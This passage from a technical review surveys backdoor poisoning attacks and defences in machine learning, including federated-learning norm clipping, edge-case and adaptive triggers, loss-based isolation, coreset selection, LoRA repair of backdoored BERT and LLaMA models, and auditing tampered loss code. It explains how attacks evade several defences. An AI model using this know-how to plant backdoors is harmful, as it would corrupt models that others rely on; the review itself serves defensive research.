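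Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping with noise on their word predictor, with less favourable results. When 5% of the 1,000 participants in each round were attackers, the attack still worked for some sentences. Bounds and noise levels strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. The two studies used different tasks and numbers of attackers, so both results may be right. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the bound, and that a better attack might stay within it.

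### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attack of the Tails* that clipping fails when the backdoor concerns "edge-case" inputs, their term for inputs that honest participants rarely have. In one example, the attacker trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, although the original dataset contained no such planes. In another, the attacker trained a tweet classifier to rate positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

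Wang and colleagues tested defences on these two tasks and on old Swedish handwriting, with an attacker taking part in one of every ten rounds. Norm clipping did not stop even an attacker who changed only the local data. They suggest that such an attacker can still insert the backdoor gradually. When the attacker also kept the update within a carefully chosen length, the attack got past every defence they tested. Larger amounts of noise could stop the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

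This fits the toy model with φ, where small pushes from separate rounds add up as long as no honest participant has inputs that use φ. Wang and colleagues tested the opposite case by giving honest participants some of the rare inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest participants' share of these inputs grew, but it was still fairly strong when they had half.

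Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a small change to one layer can install a backdoor without affecting the clean training examples. If input changes of size ε are enough to make the model give the attacker's labels, the required parameter change has a length of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\rho}$$

where n is the number of rare examples and ρ measures how distinct the layer's internal representations of all the examples are. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which would rule out most real networks and datasets. It therefore provides less support for their claim than the experiments do.

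The results of Sun et al. and Wang et al. are compatible because honest participants could correct the backdoor between attacks in Sun et al.'s experiment, but had no examples to correct it with in Wang et al.'s main experiments.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Dao and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with and without clipping. Attackers controlled 10% of participants. In the boosted attack, all the attackers took part in a single round, while in the unboosted attacks the server chose participants at random over 300 rounds. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

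| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted, fixed pattern | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Unboosted, fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Unboosted, pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Unboosted, rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Unboosted, A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
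| Unboosted, IBA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping eliminated the boosted attack but had little effect on most of the others. The results for rare inputs are consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim. On CIFAR-10, clipping also made the fixed-pattern backdoor fade sooner. Its ASR stayed above 50% for 127 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 263 without clipping.

A3FL and IBA adjust the trigger to suit the shared model. Dao and colleagues report that such triggers reached an attack success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. Part of their success therefore comes from finding patterns the model already responds to, and limiting updates cannot prevent this.

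*Hammer and Anvil* reports an even worse result for clipping. One attacker among 20 participants, who adapted to the defence, defeated it at every bound that left the model usable. Newer defences still include clipping. *TrojanDam* (2025), for example, clips large updates and also uses training that makes the shared model harder to backdoor. It sets the bound at the median length of the updates received. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected such a bound because they found it greatly reduced accuracy.

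In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) question whether boosting is a realistic threat. They report that it can significantly reduce clean accuracy, and conclude that an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed should never use it. This contradicts the early finding that boosting did not affect main-task accuracy. Accuracy may fall because boosting replaces the shared model with one trained largely on a single participant's data, which may be limited or unusual.

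Chen and colleagues also object to experiments that let attackers take part on a fixed schedule. If a server picks ten of 100 participants at random each round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of them to be nearly certain of having four selected in any given round. The chance that a given participant is selected five rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000.

Many systems may have no defence against malicious updates. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only three listed any. But 12 offered differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual contributions. Its participant-level form begins by clipping each update, so some of these platforms may already be able to block boosting.

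Clipping matters most in very large systems, where an attacker with few devices rarely gets to take part. Sun and colleagues note that a system for mobile devices might have ten million participants and choose up to 1,000 per round. Each device would then take part about once in 10,000 rounds, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that common tasks converge in fewer rounds than that. An attacker with one phone would probably get at most one chance, and would need boosting for that single update to have much effect. Without boosting, the attacker would need to take part repeatedly, and it would take 10,000 phones to average even one per round.

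## How defenders use the loss against a backdoor

A defender training on untrusted data can record each example's loss after every pass to see which examples the network learns first. The network learns many backdoors early because they are easier than the main task. A single pattern predicts the label of every poisoned image, whereas ordinary images of a class such as ships vary widely.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that under nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for more successful attacks and at higher poisoning rates.

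Even so, the defender can't just discard the images with a low loss after five passes. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 passes many clean images have a low loss too.

### Isolating examples and giving them a negative weight

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* first widens the gap between clean and poisoned losses, then trains against the examples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 the defender proceeds as follows:

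1. Train for 20 passes with a floor of 0.5 under each example's loss. Above the floor, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training raises the loss again. (A cross-entropy of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 0.61.)
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally for 60 passes on the whole dataset, including the poison, to recover clean accuracy.
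4. Train for 20 more passes at a very low learning rate with a negative weight on the isolated examples.

The loss for the last stage is

$$J = L_{rest} - L_{isolated}$$

where each term is a separate average. This is the λ form with λ = −1, applied to the examples that the defender suspects. The floor matters a great deal for finding them. With a *BadNets* trigger on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the isolated images were really poisoned without the floor, compared with 100% with it.

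Isolating 1% of the data is enough when 10% is poisoned, which may be because the loss on the isolated images is averaged separately from the loss on the rest. Of 50,000 images, 5,000 are poisoned and the defender isolates 500 of them. The other 4,500 make up 9.1% of L_rest, so they push the model towards the backdoor with a weight of 0.091, while the isolated images push it away with a weight of 1. If all the poisoned images have similar gradients, the net effect is to remove the backdoor. In a single average, 4,500 images would push the model towards the backdoor and only 500 would push it away, so the model would keep the backdoor.

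A weight of zero is much less effective than a negative weight. When the defender dropped the isolated 1% of the data and retrained from scratch, the remaining poison still gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Dropping 20% of the data lowered the ASR to 11.2%, while the negative weight on 1% lowered it to 3.0%.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best of the three older defences tested. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%, but this could be because only the defended models trained on randomly cropped and flipped images during the middle 60 passes. At a poisoning rate of 70%, the defence still worked against *BadNets* but left ASRs of 62% and 69% for two other attacks.

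### What false isolation costs

Giving clean examples a negative weight does harm. Suppose the defender isolates 500 of 50,000 images with a precision of 26%, so that 130 are poisoned and 370 are clean. Suppose the 370 clean images belong to a group of 2,000 similar, easy images, such as white aeroplanes against a clear sky.

Because the two averages are separate, each isolated image has 99 times the weight of an image in the rest of the data. The 370 isolated aeroplanes have a total weight of 36,630 against the correct label, while the other 1,630 have a total weight of 1,630 in favour of it. Training therefore pushes the network to mislabel aeroplanes of this kind. If it mislabels all of them, and they also make up 4% of the test set, clean accuracy falls by four percentage points. The correct label would have more total weight only if the defender had isolated fewer than 20 of the 2,000.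 Deleting the 370 images instead would have almost no effect on accuracy, since 1,630 similar ones would remain.

The low learning rate limits this damage, but cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, and its gradient gets larger as the network becomes more wrong, so the negative term keeps changing the weights.

On a dataset with no poison, every isolated example is a false positive. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports only a small drop in accuracy in that case, from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ran the same defence on a different network and found larger drops, from 94.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 37.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Other parts of the method, such as the loss floor, may have contributed to these drops, but losing this much accuracy is a serious drawback for a defender who doesn't know whether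 the data is poisoned.

### Triggers that the network learns slowly

The main objection to loss-based isolation is that not every backdoor is easy to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* argues that attackers can't get around the defense by using a trigger that is harder to learn, because the attack would then be less effective or need much more poison. Later results do not support that argument. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, is slower to learn than a fixed pattern. Yet Zhao and Wressnegger report that it and seven other attacks all reached an ASR of at least 95% on undefended networks, mostly with 5% of the data poisoned.

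In their runs, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* left WaNet with an average ASR of 60.0% on CIFAR-10 and 94.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 49 percentage points over five runs, so the defence probably worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others. This is a serious problem because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which kind of run they had.

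In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, the network learned the baseline attack only after about 70 passes, so a defender who isolates examples after 20 passes would presumably see no signal from it.

### Selecting clean examples by cumulative entropy

Zhao and Wressnegger search for examples to keep rather than poisoned ones to remove. They look for a coreset, a smaller set of informative examples that can stand in for the whole dataset, and leave out any example the network classifies with high confidence too early in training. They can reject many clean examples because they don't need to keep them all.

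They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. Unlike the loss, entropy does not depend on the example's label.

The entropy from a single pass proved unreliable, especially late in training, when the network is confident about nearly every example. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore rescale the entropies after each pass to run from 0 to 1 and average them over 40 passes. An example that the network learned early keeps a low average even if the entropies of other examples fall later.

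The defender first runs ten warm-up passes, which determine the size of the coreset. In each of the 40 selection passes that follow, the defender trains the network on all the data, then makes it less sure of the examples it is already uncertain about by replacing their labels with much softer targets. With ten classes, the target is a probability of 0.19 for the given label and 0.09 for each of the others. This widens the gap between clean and poisoned examples, and because the target is fixed, the outputs can't grow without limit as they can under a negative weight. Any damage to the network is harmless because the defender uses it only to choose examples and trains a new one from scratch on the coreset.

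The table shows CIFAR-10 results from the same study, averaged over five runs. A-Blend and Blend both mix a second image into the picture, and "low frequency" adds a smooth pattern over the whole image.

| Attack | ASR, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | ASR, coreset | Clean accuracy, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | Clean accuracy, coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 0.4% | 1.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| IAB | 3.1% | 1.2% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
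| Blend | 35.0% | 0.8% | 88.3% | 94.6% |
| Low frequency | 41.4% | 3.0% | 89.4% | 94.1% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 0.9% | 88.6% | 94.1% |
| A-Blend | 62.4% | 5.7% | 83.9% | 94.4% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 25.6% | 1.8% | 88.6% | 94.4% |

Undefended networks averaged 94.4% accuracy, so using the coreset barely lowered accuracy, although it held only about 55% of the data. On unpoisoned data, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. The whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 25% longer on Tiny-ImageNet.

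Slow triggers still make the selection harder. Entropy alone left some WaNet images in the coreset, and the defence needed the warm-up and the softened labels to reduce their share to 0.2%. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theory behind it, so there is no guarantee that it would exclude images with a slower trigger.

### Training settings that weaken the backdoor

A defender may be able to weaken a backdoor without identifying any poisoned examples. Cinà and colleagues argue in *Backdoor Learning Curves* that some training settings keep clean accuracy high and the backdoor weak, because a strongly regularized model can't become complex enough to learn both the clean task and the backdoor. They advise developers to regularize as strongly as they can while giving up only a little accuracy.

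The toy model with a penalty on φ behaves this way when λ is small. When λ is large, a stronger penalty gives hardly any protection.

Most of the evidence comes from simple two-class classifiers. For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues varied training length and network size rather than an explicit penalty. With 5% poisoning, stopping after 10 epochs instead of 50 lowered ResNet-18's attack success rate (ASR) from 53% to 42% and its clean accuracy from 97.4% to 95.9%. With 15% poisoning, stopping early hardly changed the ASR.

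Choosing the best settings is also difficult for a real defender. Cinà and colleagues propose a measure of how quickly a model learns a backdoor. For simple classifiers, this measure avoids retraining at every setting. But computing it requires triggered examples, so the defender has to invent a trigger and hope that the attacker's trigger behaves similarly.

### Repairing a finished model

People who download a model usually have no access to its training data and no record of its losses. They can still fine-tune it on clean data of their own, but the usual low-rank method, LoRA, leaves most backdoors in place. Luong and Chen trace this to the size and direction of LoRA's changes. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + sΔW, where ΔW is the trained addition and s a scaling factor. For a linear classifier, their assumptions imply that the correct label wins on triggered inputs if

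$$s > \frac{\sigma_W}{\rho\,\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the two matrices, which measure how much each can stretch an input. The number ρ is at most 1 and has to be positive. It measures how strongly the addition supports the correct label, minus how much the trigger disturbs it. If σ_W is 20 times σ_Δ and ρ is 0.5, s has to exceed 40. (Their printed threshold is lower by a factor for the strength of the backdoor, but they assume only a minimum strength, and the guarantee needs a maximum.)

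Raising s alone eventually damages clean accuracy, so the defence regularized low-rank adaptation (RoRA) makes three changes. During fine-tuning, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights, so that the addition has to learn more of the clean task. It also penalises overlap between the addition and the main directions of the original matrix, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales up the addition until its largest singular value matches that of the original matrix.

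| Model | Trigger | Task | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RoRA | Clean accuracy, LoRA | Clean accuracy, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | Film reviews | 99.7% | 7.5% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA | Rare word | Film reviews | 100% | 2.3% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| BERT | Sentence | Product reviews | 84.2% | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| BERT | Sentence | Grammar | 100% | 60.1% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | Grammar | 99.8% | 74.9% | 82.4% | 79.4% |

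RoRA works well on reviews but poorly on the grammar task when the trigger is a sentence, where even full fine-tuning left the ASR at 98% or more. Its success can also depend on settings that the defender can't check, because without the trigger the defender sees only the clean accuracy. When Luong and Chen switched off 5% of LLaMA's weights instead of 10%, the ASR on film reviews was 54%.

Negative weights can also work on a model that has already been trained, if the defender can reconstruct the trigger. In one test with 500 clean images, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* combined its unlearning step with Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for likely triggers. The success rates of four attacks fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points.

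Defenders can also suppress the backdoor inside the model. Mahmoud and colleagues found internal features that several backdoors in language models share. Suppressing one of these features reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misclassify sentiment, but by only 44% for one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Finding such features requires a clean version of the model for comparison.

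For language models, defending before training may work better than repairing the trained model. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) uses another language model to rewrite every training example, with similar harmless examples as a guide. Across four models and five backdoors that elicit harmful answers, this lowered the average ASR from 74.6% to 30.7%. A method that changes the fine-tuning loss lowered it to 68.6%, and one that filters the finished model's output lowered it to 49.0%. Rewriting may be less effective against a backdoor whose output looks harmless, such as a switch to German.

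### When the attacker ran the training or changed the loss code

Which of these defences a victim can use depends on what the attacker controlled.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Attacker supplied only data | Attacker ran the training | Attacker changed the loss code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-loss isolation, coreset selection | Poisoned data and control of training | Yes | No | No |
| Rewriting the training text | Poisoned data, before training | Yes | No | No |
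| Stronger regularization | Control of training | Yes | No | Possibly |
| RoRA | Model and clean task data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a trusted loss function |
| Trigger reconstruction and unlearning | Model and a few clean examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a trusted loss function |
| Testing the loss code | The code | No use | No | Yes |

A company that trains the model for a customer can poison its own copy of the data, so inspecting the customer's copy won't reveal the attack. But the customer can use that clean copy to fine-tune the model. In federated learning, the server has no access to the data or the losses, so it has to rely on measures such as norm clipping.

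Altered loss code defeats data filtering for a different reason. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack creates its triggered inputs during training, so the stored dataset contains no poison. Any examples the defender isolates are clean, and retraining with the same code on a coreset would plant the backdoor again.

The defender therefore has to check the code itself. Reviewers can start with what the loss function receives. An ordinary classification loss needs only the network's outputs and the labels, so a function that also takes the network and its inputs, or runs the network again, is worth a closer look. Some legitimate losses do this too, so it does not prove an attack. Unexplained extra time or memory per batch is a similar warning sign.

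Tests should compare the loss with a known value, since the tests that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined checked only its shape. For example, if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, cross-entropy should be 0.105. If the code also computed a backdoor loss of 4.6 and gave each loss a weight of 0.5, it would return 2.35, and even a crude test would catch the discrepancy.

One test before training is not enough, because the attack on ImageNet began only when the network had nearly learned its main task. It is safer to recompute the loss throughout training with a separately written function, using the same outputs and labels. The two losses have to match to within rounding error, because the attack may change the loss only slightly. Once the network has learned both tasks, the clean loss might be 0.05 and the backdoor loss 0.02, and the altered code would return 0.035, which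 would look like ordinary variation between batches on a training curve.

If the values differ and review confirms that the code is malicious, the defender can retrain from scratch with the trusted function. Fine-tuning the existing model might leave part of the backdoor in place, but a new model would never be trained on the trigger if the attacker changed nothing else.
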